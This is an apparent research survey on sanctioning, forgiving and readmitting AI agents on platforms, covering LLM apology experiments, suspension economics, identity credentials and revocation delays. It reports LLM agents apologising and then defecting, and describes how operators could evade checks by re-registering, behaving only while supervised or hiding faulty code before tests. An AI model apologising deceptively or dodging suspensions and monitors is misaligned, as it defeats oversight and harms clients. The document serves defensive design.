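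A rule that only counts flags can also punish an agent several times for one fault. Suppose an operator installs a faulty template and the judge flags five jobs that the agent was doing at the same time. If suspensions start at one period and double with each flag, the agent would be suspended for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 periods, although the operator has had no chance to respond to a warning. It would be better to count the five flags as one incident when setting the suspension, while still refunding all five clients. Any flag after the operator claims to have fixed the template should count in full. The platform has to establish that the flags share a cause before merging them, since otherwise a saboteur could do all its harm at once and get a single light penalty.

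### Apologies and compensation

An agent can apologise to return sooner, but the apology may not predict what it does next. Ufeoshi and colleagues collected 8,640 records of pairs of agents in a prisoner's dilemma, with both agents in a pair running on the same model. They told the agents how the last round had supposedly ended and asked each whether it wanted to apologise. Each agent then saw the other's answer and chose its next move.

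GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they defected. After exploiting a partner and apologising, they cooperated 96% and 99% of the time, respectively, but their partners cooperated only 66% and 46% of the time. After exploiting its partner, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it did not.

After both agents had defected, Mistral Large 3 cooperated less often if it apologised (49% of the time) than if it didn't (94%). It also apologised when its partner had exploited it. In 30 such games with no earlier history, both agents apologised and then defected every time.

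In 480 of the records, an agent that apologised could also compensate its partner by taking over some of the partner's penalty points. The table shows what happened after one agent exploited the other.

| Model | Apologies with compensation | Both agents then cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
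| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Compensation may have helped with Gemini, because its partners cooperated after only 4 of the 22 apologies that came without it. But Claude pairs returned to mutual cooperation more often without compensation, in 9 of 16 games. The agents chose whether to compensate, so these differences may have had other causes.

Evolutionary models of apology suggest that a payment must exceed what the offender gained. The average payment here was at least 3.5 points for every AI model, while exploiting a partner saved only 2 points in two of the three versions of the game, so small payments don't obviously explain the failures. But this is a weak test of costly apologies because the game ended after one more move and the payment was only a number in the agents' prompts.

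Not every broken promise was necessarily deceptive. Claude sometimes proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection.

A platform should not readmit an agent just because it makes a statement like these. When agents had exploited a partner and then said they were acting to repair trust, mutual cooperation followed in about 74% of Claude's games and 23% of Mistral's. A statement is evidence of good behaviour only if agents that will behave well make it more often than agents that won't, and a language model can easily write one in either case. An operator's account of what went wrong is more useful because the platform can check its claims, such as which template contained the debugging line.

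### When the rest of the group objects

Other agents' reactions to an offence may matter more than the offender's apology. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) had agents in two groups share points for ten rounds. In a scripted continuation, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along.

After that, one of four things happened: the two offenders apologised, they returned the points, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or there was no response. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, Chen asked the agents how strongly they identified with each group. Scores run from −6 (complete identification with the other group) to +6 (complete identification with their own).

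| Model | Nothing | Apology | Points returned | Reprimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.9 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of 15 OpenAI models, while time alone repaired almost nothing. Terra's behaviour followed the same order. When dividing ten points, it gave its own group 2.3 more points than the other group if nothing had happened, 6.1 more after an apology, 6.9 more after restitution and 9.3 more after a reprimand.

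But the agents regained trust only in the group. Victims running on the stronger models still gave the offenders about 0 of 10 points, whatever the remedy. A public reprimand is therefore no reason to readmit the offender, though it might help a platform keep the victim's trust in the other providers.

If a platform publishes its sanctions, its clients may also see less need to punish offenders themselves. In a related test, Chen let agents give up a point to disavow a group member caught cheating. All the GPT-4.1 agents did so when the rest of the group stayed silent, compared with 67% when the group had condemned the cheater.

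### Forgiveness rules written by models

If a platform lets each agent decide when to forgive, the result depends on how well models design strategies that handle errors. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each style of prompt, and ChatGPT-4o turned them into programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

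With the standard prompt, two of Claude's cooperative strategies playing each other averaged 2.99 points per round without errors and 2.07 with errors. The average for ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies fell from 3.00 to 2.62. When errors occur, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points in the long run, and two generous players that forgive a third of defections average about 2.74 at this error rate. Claude's cooperative strategies therefore recovered from errors worse than plain tit-for-tat.

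Claude did better when the prompt described a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and introduced the game only after Claude had drafted a plan. Its cooperative strategies then averaged 2.51 points in games with errors. Willis and colleagues suggest that the realistic setting helped Claude treat a partner's aggressive move as a possible accident.

Willis and colleagues also simulated evolution in populations of 12, where players with higher scores were more likely to be copied, until every player had the same attitude. When the attitudes started in equal numbers, the share of Claude populations that became entirely aggressive rose from 4% without errors to 15% with them. When Claude had first criticised and revised its own strategies, the share rose from 16% to 37%. The researchers think errors help mild aggression escape retaliation, because opponents can't be sure it deserves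 any.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the tournaments with four newer models and three styles of prompt. Without errors, cooperative strategies took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations. Errors made aggressive takeovers more common in all 12. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the standard prompt, for example, their share rose from 2% to 24%. With errors, aggressive takeovers exceeded a third, the level expected by chance, in only three combinations. Cooperation held up better under errors with Sonnet 4.6 than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

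These results support giving agents a tested rule for handling apparent defections instead of letting each one invent its own. If a strategy is written as a program, an operator can also test how it handles errors before deploying it. However, the errors in the tournaments were reversed moves that both players could see, so the results do not show how well the strategies would handle a judge's mistakes.

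### How far wording moves these results

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, show how sensitive such experiments can be to prompt format. They had two GPT-5.2 agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same instructions to act strategically. The agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the instructions were in a paragraph, but only 23.0% of the time when they were in a descriptive bulleted list.

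The three formats tested differed by up to 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Describing the game differently changed cooperation by 3 to 19 points, and changing the format of the agents' memory changed it by 1 to 14.

In three of the four models, changing the format affected cooperation more when agents played each other than when they faced fixed strategies. For GPT-5.2, cooperation shifted by 27 points on average against fixed strategies, but by 75 when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. A small change in one agent's behaviour can alter the other's response, which then affects the first agent's next move.

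In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that claims should be no stronger than the robustness audits that support them. By that standard, the rankings of models in the trust and apology experiments are provisional. Comparing each model with a memoryless version of itself controls for its general tendency to check, but a differently worded prompt could still change how much trust the model develops.

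There is also some reason for caution about the experiment on betrayal by a group, because its results may depend on wording. Chen tried four wordings of the point-sharing task. Shared history made GPT-4.1 mini favour its own group by an extra 3.8 points under the original wording, but had no effect under a plain-prose version. In nine stronger models, the effect appeared under every wording. These tests measured favouritism between groups, so it remains unclear whether a reprimand would still work better than an apology under other wordings.

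Operators write their agents' prompts, so two clients built on the same model may respond quite differently to a provider's first failure. A platform that tests how clients regain trust should therefore include a range of real operators' prompts.

### Designs for computable forgiveness

A platform can reduce its dependence on these dispositions by calculating forgiveness itself. Vasalou and Pitt (2005), in *Reinventing Forgiveness*, proposed a way to do this for people in online communities. In their design, an offence gives the victim a negative view of the offender, and four considerations can then improve it:

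- The offence: how severe it was, whether it looked intentional, and what the offender had done before.
- Repair: whether the offender apologised or did something at least as good as the offence was bad.
- The relationship: whether the two had worked together before and the victim had benefited.
- Empathy: whether the offender was visibly embarrassed or resembled the victim.

Software would score each consideration and combine the scores, giving the most weight to the severity of the offence. An apology could therefore settle a minor offence but not a grave one. The database agent's good record and the obvious debugging line would count in its favour, but leaking a customer table is a severe offence, and fixing the script would not make up for it.

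Vasalou and Pitt also separate forgiveness from trust. A victim can forgive one act and still rely on the offender less. A platform could similarly restore an agent's standing but block its access to customer data for a while.

Using the empathy score for AI agents would be a mistake, because a language model can express embarrassment whenever that helps it, and a judge that favours similar offenders would be lenient towards agents that share its faults. The judge would also often have to guess the score for intent.

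*In praise of forgiveness* (Vasalou, Hopfensitz and Pitt, 2008) tested how people regain trust in someone who has offended accidentally or only occasionally. An apology restored the victim's trust only if the offender then cooperated. Trust recovered immediately when the system presented evidence that the offender was trustworthy. If client agents respond similarly, a platform can help an agent regain trust by publishing evidence in its favour. The platform has to be sure of that evidence, because clients may stop checking the agent as soon as they see it.

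### What should earn early readmission

**Time served** doesn't show a platform whether an agent has changed, but it preserves deterrence. If operators could always end a 13-period suspension after three periods, an agent would lose only about 3v per flag, where v is what an honest agent earns per period. Deterring a gain of 2v requires a loss of 10.5v per flag.

**Restitution** can make up the difference. If each flag brought a three-period suspension and a payment of about 8v, harm would again be unprofitable. Honest agents would lose as much to false flags as before, but clients would lose less of the honest agents' work, and the payments could go to victims. A payment does not show that an agent is safe, though, because a saboteur with a rich buyer can afford it.

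**Supervised work** provides the missing information. After one flag, the agent is 51% likely to be harmful, and it takes about 14 clean tasks to bring that probability back to the original 5%. With a stricter check that catches 80% of harmful jobs at the same false-positive rate, two clean tasks are enough. The platform could avoid putting clients at risk by giving the agent an invented customer table and watching where the script sends it. An operator who knows about the supervision can have the agent behave until it ends, so supervised work is better at revealing faults than deliberate harm.

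**Verified repair** is the best reason to release an agent whose fault was accidental. The platform can rerun the flagged job and several variations to confirm that the agent's script no longer copies the table. But a malicious operator can remove the copying code before the test and put it back later. An agent flagged by mistake has nothing to repair, so it needs an appeal.

The right combination therefore depends on the cause:

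| Cause of the flag | Reasonable condition for return |
|---|---|
| The judge made a mistake | Immediate return after a successful appeal, with the flag removed |
| Accidental fault | Verified repair and a few supervised tasks |
| Someone compromised the agent | Verified repair of the weakness, then supervised tasks of the same kind |
| The model is disposed to cause harm | A different or retrained model, followed by much longer supervision |
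| The operator intended harm | No early return |
| Unknown | The full suspension, or a shorter one with a payment, followed by supervised tasks |

An operator who intended harm will try to make it look like an accident, so the platform should require evidence before it applies one of the milder conditions. For example, it could ask for the template's edit history to see whether the debugging line was there before the agent took the job.

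## Identity, suspension and revocation systems for AI agents

A suspension works only if the platform recognises the agent when it comes back. The operator of the database agent could avoid a 13-period suspension by registering the same script under a new name the same day. This is called whitewashing, and websites faced it long before AI agents did.

### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a large population whose members meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Players come and go, occasionally make mistakes, and can change their names at any time. An offender with a new name looks exactly like a newcomer, so players cannot treat newcomers well without treating these offenders well too. Cooperation survives if all newcomers, including honest ones, accept poor treatment from established players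 before they gain full standing. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain much more cooperation than this.

The suspension model used earlier gives a rough idea of how much an operator must lose by replacing a flagged agent for suspensions to deter cheating. Let c be that total loss, including fees and the trade the operator misses while the new agent is on probation. The operator will serve a suspension only if it loses less that way than by replacing the agent, so it never loses more than c per flag. Deterring a gain of 2v takes a loss of 10.5v per flag, so c must be at least 10.5v.

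If the platform relies on probation alone, newcomers must go about 13 periods without earnings, the same length as the suspension they might be escaping. An honest newcomer with a discount factor of 0.99 loses 12% of its future income. An entry fee of 10.5v would let the platform trust newcomers immediately, but an agent that expects only ten periods of work would never pay it. Friedman and Resnick also object that entry fees shut out players who have little to gain.

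A deposit is easier on honest operators because the platform returns it when an agent retires in good standing and keeps it if the operator abandons a sanctioned agent. Small operators would still have to tie up the money.

### Why escalation suffers most

None of the three rules works when new names are free. Permanent exclusion lasts only until the operator registers again, and no operator has a reason to wait out a fixed suspension. If replacing a name costs 10.5v, both rules can again deter a violation that gains 2v, although permanent exclusion then amounts to a fine of 10.5v.

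Escalation requires identities that are much more expensive to replace. Under the ladder that starts at seven periods and doubles with each flag, an honest agent loses about 6v from the first suspension and about 5v more from the prospect of longer ones. An operator who can replace the agent for 10.5v will do so at the second flag, so the longer suspensions never happen. This reduces the loss from the first flag to about 7.6v, which makes sabotage profitable. For this ladder to deter a gain of 2v, replacement would have to cost about 34v, more than three times as much as under the other rules.

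A ladder of sanctions that starts with a warning is weaker still, since an operator can use up the warning and then return under a new identity with a clean record. Platforms that want mild first penalties therefore need to recognise returning operators more reliably than platforms that punish every flag equally.

Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is a free name that its owner cannot replace. An intermediary checks that a person has not already had a name for the platform, then certifies one using a blind signature, which lets it sign the name without seeing it. Newcomers no longer need to pay dues, and the intermediary cannot connect names to people. But this works only if the intermediary can count those who receive names, and people are much easier to count than AI agents.

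### What exactly the platform sanctions

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish four things that an identity system might identify: the trained model, the agent (a model with particular instructions and tools), a single running copy, and the authority that somebody has delegated to that copy. One agent can run as thousands of copies at once, and nobody can enforce a limit of one copy without tying the agent to particular hardware.

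A platform can therefore aim the same sanction at several different targets:

| What the platform blocks | What stops working | How the operator can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A running instance | One copy | Start another copy |
| A key | Every agent using that key | Get a new key |
| A configuration | One combination of model, instructions and tools | Change the instructions slightly |
| A model version | Every agent built on it, whoever runs it | Switch to another version |
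| An operator | All of that operator's agents | Register another company |

Blocking one instance achieves little against an operator who can copy it. Suppose an operator runs 50 copies of a harmful agent, each with its own record, and a judge flags one harmful job in five. The copies do about 250 harmful jobs before they average one flag each. If the platform keeps a single record for the operator, the second flag comes after about ten harmful jobs.

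However, a record for the whole operator has to account for how much work its agents do. Fifty honest copies that complete 100 tasks each will collect about 50 false flags, enough to put any operator at the top of a sanctions ladder based on the number of flags. The platform should instead compare the operator's flag rate with the rate it expects from honest work.

Shared keys are a poor substitute for individual identities. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If one agent copies customer data without permission, revoking a shared key stops every agent that uses it, and the platform may still be unable to identify the one responsible.

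Blocking a model version affects unrelated operators. It makes sense if the model is causing the harm, and the distribution of flags can help show this. Suppose agents built on one model complete 5,000 tasks for 200 operators, and honest work should produce about 50 flags. If there are 100 flags and most are on two operators' agents, the platform should investigate those two operators. If the flags are spread across nearly all 200 operators, the fault probably lies in the model or in how the judge evaluates its work, and the platform should rule out a judging error before blocking the model.

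If updating an agent wipes its record, an operator can clear every flag by changing one line of the script. But if a flagged version's restrictions carry over to every later version, the operator gains nothing by fixing the fault. The platform can avoid both problems by recording the flag against the operator, blocking only the faulty version, and allowing a repaired version once it passes the platform's checks.

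*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ID system that would support this division. Each running instance would have its own ID, because two instances of one model can have different users and behave differently. The ID could identify the person or company that answers for the agent, as a number plate does for a car, and could link sub-agents to the agent that created them. A platform could then stop a compromised instance within seconds and decide later whether to penalize its operator.

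### How credentials work

A credential is a signed statement about an agent that others can check. For the database agent, it might work like this:

1. The operator proves its identity to an issuer. The agent generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
2. The issuer signs a credential that contains the public key, the operator's identity, the agent's permissions and an expiry time.
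3. When the agent bids for a job, the platform sends it a random number, and the agent signs it with the private key. This shows that the agent holds the key and has not just copied somebody's credential.
4. The platform checks both signatures and the expiry time, and finds out whether the issuer has suspended or revoked the credential.

Many agents instead carry an API key, a fixed password for software. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that such keys prove nothing about identity, because anyone who obtains one can use it. Operators also often leave them in logs and configuration files.

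**Short-lived certificates** expire unless the issuer renews them. The issuer can suspend an agent by refusing to renew its certificate for a set time, or exclude it by refusing permanently. If certificates last one hour, a flagged agent has half an hour left on average, and at most an hour. Shorter certificates reduce this delay but make the platform more dependent on the issuer, since an outage longer than the certificate's lifetime stops every honest agent as well.

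**Status lists** let an issuer withdraw a credential before it expires. Each credential contains a position in a published list, and the platform checks that position for the credential's current status. Two bits per credential are enough to record "valid", "suspended" or "revoked", so a list covering a million agents takes up only 250 kilobytes before compression. The World Wide Web Consortium's Bitstring Status List standard defines separate purposes for revocation and suspension. An issuer can reverse a suspension but not a revocation. Platforms download the whole list, so the issuer does not learn which agent they are checking.

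**Certificate holds** do a similar job for X.509 certificates, the type that websites use. An issuer can put a certificate on hold, then either release it or revoke it permanently. A hold suits a flag that is still under investigation. The format has allowed holds for decades, but the industry's rules for public website certificates forbid them. A system for agents therefore could not simply copy current web practice.

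| Mechanism | Permanent exclusion | Fixed-length suspension | Escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived certificate | Never renew it | Refuse renewal for a set time | Refuse renewal for longer each time |
| Revocation list | Yes | Only by issuing a new credential later | Only by issuing new credentials and linking their records |
| Status list with suspension | Yes, using the revoked status | Yes, with a timer | Yes, with a timer and a count of flags |
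| Certificate hold | Yes, by turning the hold into a revocation | Yes, by releasing it on a set date | Yes, with a count of flags |

None of these mechanisms counts flags or keeps a record of an operator whose credential has expired. Permanent exclusion requires a list of excluded operators that outlasts their credentials, and escalating sanctions also require each operator's history. A fixed-term suspension requires less stored data, but the issuer must still recognise an operator who asks for a new credential before the suspension ends.

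### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

Governments and standards bodies agree that agents need identities, but are still working out what those identities should be. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST asked whether an agent's identifying information should be fixed or last only for one task. If an identity lasts only for one task, a suspension cannot carry over to the next unless the identity points to an operator or some other lasting record.

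The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). A separate NIST inquiry into agent security also produced many comments on identity. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those who want agents to have unique credentials that a system can revoke at machine speed. In its comments, the OpenID Foundation (2026) blames many current risks on poor trust governance, such as improvised lists of approved agents and weak ways of revoking access, rather than on weak encryption.

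NIST's August post takes a clearer position than the concept paper. It calls for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them, and for this to build on existing standards. NIST expects consumer agents to be harder to handle than company agents, because people often give an agent their own password, and a platform may then mistake the agent for its user. NIST continued the series in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

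The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is also considering what to identify. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes its recent meeting in San Francisco. Two working groups, one on delegated access and one on the identity of running software, discussed how existing identifiers do not clearly distinguish a program from one running instance of it. Another session covered how to trace actions through a chain of agents.

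*Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes short-lived identities bound to the signature of an agent's current code and model. Services would check these identities at every critical operation, and if someone had tampered with the database agent's script, the signature would no longer match. But a legitimate update also changes the signature, so a platform that tied its records to these identities alone would give operators a clean record with every release.

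### Trust scores that fall without evidence

Credentials show who an agent is, and some proposals add a score for how it behaves. Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, submitted one such design to the IETF in April as an individual draft, with a stated expiry date of 6 October. Independent scanners examine an agent's output and sign their findings, and other agents use these to calculate a trust score between 0 and 1. Without fresh findings, the score decays:

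T(t) = T(t₀) × e^(−λ(t − t₀)),

where λ is the rate of decay. An agent needs a score of at least 0.7 to count as trusted, and it goes into quarantine below 0.4. New agents start at 0.5, or 0.65 if a verified person stands behind them, and their scores decay twice as fast. Through decay alone, a newcomer at 0.5 would reach quarantine about seven times as fast as an established agent at 0.9.

A quarantined agent must pass the entry test again to return, however long it has waited, and it returns on the same terms as a newcomer. This removes most of the benefit of whitewashing, since an offender with a new name would start in the same position. The design achieves this by treating honest newcomers like readmitted offenders, as Friedman and Resnick's result would lead us to expect.

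The entry requirements are fairly light. An agent can create its own identifier for free, and its probation requires at least two hours of regular signals plus tests by several scanners. An operator trying to sell a stolen customer table could easily wait that long.

The draft's rules also appear to contain an error. A newcomer's score cannot rise above its starting value during probation, but the newcomer needs a score of 0.7 to leave probation. If platforms followed both rules literally, no newcomer would become trusted. Pelto presumably intended the cap to lift once the agent meets the other requirements.

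Microsoft's governance toolkit for agents implements both a score and a temporary quarantine. *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* describes a monitor that quarantines an agent after more than 100 calls in a minute, 20 failures in a row or ten attempts to use something outside its permissions. The quarantine ends automatically after 15 minutes unless the system's operator changes the setting. A fixed-length suspension like this works better against a malfunctioning script than against a deliberate attacker, who can wait for it to end.

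A separate score from 0 to 1,000 combines policy compliance, security, output quality and two other measures. An agent starts at about 500, and the toolkit automatically revokes it if the score drops below 300. The score reacts slowly because each new observation counts for only a tenth of the measure it affects. If all five measures start at their midpoint and the toolkit records one policy violation and one security violation for the stolen table, the score falls only from 500 to 475. It would take 16 violations of each kind to bring the score below 300. Bad output alone could not lead to revocation, because output quality accounts for only 100 of the starting 500 points.

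This slowness protects honest agents from occasional false flags, but a platform that relied on the defaults to handle grave harm would react far too late, so it would need a separate rule that stops the agent immediately. The toolkit also has a "suspended" status that an administrator can set during an investigation.

### A chance to remedy before revocation

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that treats revocation as a legal act as well as a technical one. A register would link each agent to a legally responsible person, and machine-readable contracts would set out what can trigger revocation. For some triggers, the contract can give the operator time to remedy a breach before revocation.

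A remedy period is a sensible form of forgiveness for an accidental fault. An operator who removes the debugging line within the agreed time could keep the agent's authority, and the register would contain evidence of the repair. But an agent that copies customer tables should not keep working while its operator looks for the fault. The proposal also lets a contract narrow an agent's permissions where full revocation would cause a large loss, and a platform could use this to block access to customer data during the remedy period.

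Revoking a credential would also cancel every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. Unregistered copies would have no valid credential, so they could not deal with organisations that admit only registered agents. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that this would not stop someone from running a copy of an openly available model on their own hardware. It would only limit what that copy could obtain from others.

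### Orders that arrive late

Even a correct revocation does nothing until it reaches the software that lets the agent act. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with eight gateways, programs that allow or block an agent's tool calls. A central server sent the revocation to two relays, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers then cut one relay's connection to its gateways.

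That relay confirmed receiving and storing the revocation, so the process appeared complete from the central server. But the relay's four gateways still accepted the old authority. Of 225 calls that should have failed, 112 went through and changed files or databases. The failure occurred in all 30 rounds and again when the team repeated the experiment on newly built systems. The share of about half reflects how the researchers divided calls between the relays, so it doesn't measure how often revocations fail in practice.

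The team also tested a working agent that chose each step after seeing the result of the last. When revocation reached the relays but not the gateways, the agent made 344 further calls, and 145 of them had real effects. When the gateways enforced the revocation, they refused all 31 further calls.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a system should report a revocation as complete only after every gateway has confirmed that it is enforcing the order and separate checks have found no further effects during a set period. If a platform instead starts a 13-period suspension when it sends the order, it may count time during which the agent was still working. Short-lived certificates are a backstop, because a gateway that never receives the order will still refuse an expired certificate.

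The delay can also cost the operator money. Blycha and colleagues point out that, under common law, an operator who has presented an agent as authorised may remain bound by the agent's deals with people who have not heard of the revocation. Their system would record when the revocation order reached each counterparty, so a contract could determine who pays for losses between the order's issue and its arrival.

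### No issuer that everyone trusts

A platform can recognise returning operators only if it trusts whoever checked their identity. Otsuka and colleagues find that existing products issue credentials in incompatible formats and rely on different authorities, and that no single standard covers an agent's identity from registration to accountability. If one issuer bans an operator, the operator can go to another. Getting a new name is therefore only as hard as it is at the most lenient issuer the platform accepts, so one careless issuer can undermine the rest.

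A certifier may also have little reason to be careful. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One analysis they cite found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than those without its seal. An issuer that earns a fee for each agent would be similarly tempted to approve doubtful operators.

A single marketplace can avoid much of this by issuing its own credentials and requiring a deposit. The problem is greater on the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents that meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats the open internet as a separate setting for this reason. The report, written for the Australian government, includes identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

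### Privacy and the power of the list

The identities that make sanctions enforceable also make people easier to track. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Websites already learn a lot from people's browsing, but instructions to an agent can also reveal why people are searching. If several services can tell that different agents belong to the same person, they can combine what they know about that person. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers.

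A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's real identity and disclose it only for legal action. A person could also have one name per platform that they could not replace, as Friedman and Resnick suggested, so that each platform could enforce its own sanctions without linking the person's activity across platforms. But platforms could not then warn one another about an operator who sells customer data, which seems acceptable for low-risk work. A platform that handles medical or financial data has a stronger case for asking the intermediary whether another platform has excluded the same operator.

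Whoever maintains a widely used list can put an operator out of business, by mistake or on purpose. Spreading that power among several organisations reduces this risk. In Pelto's design, scanners regularly examine the same test input, and the system excludes any scanner whose result differs too much from the majority's. That would catch a dishonest scanner, but it would also exclude an accurate one whenever the others shared an error, as judges built on language models often do.

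### One platform's mistake on every platform

Shared blocklists catch more harmful agents, but they also spread mistaken exclusions. Suppose an agent works on ten platforms, and each platform independently excludes 2% of honest agents and 30% of harmful ones in a year. If the platforms keep separate lists, an honest agent loses 2% of its trade on average. If each platform copies every exclusion, an honest agent has an 18% chance of losing all its trade, and a harmful agent has a 97% chance.

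| Rule for exclusion from all ten platforms | Honest agents excluded | Harmful agents excluded |
|---|---|---|
| One platform has excluded the agent | 18% | 97% |
| Two platforms have excluded it independently | 1.6% | 85% |

If platforms wait until a second platform has reported an agent before restricting it, they avoid most mistaken restrictions and still catch most harmful agents. The platform that first reported the agent can keep it out in the meantime. If the harm is grave, other platforms might restrict the agent after one report while they investigate.

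When two platforms make findings against the same agent, the second finding adds little if both used the same judge. If one platform excludes an agent because another did, a third may count one finding as two. Every entry should therefore name the platform that examined the evidence, the judge it used and the output in question.

A shared list of exclusions also needs a way to withdraw them. If the first platform finds out that the server was the client's own backup machine, every platform that copied the entry has to delete it. Some will miss the message, just as some gateways miss a revocation. Entries that expire unless the original platform renews them would limit the damage, because a mistaken entry would disappear once renewals stopped, even on platforms that missed the message.
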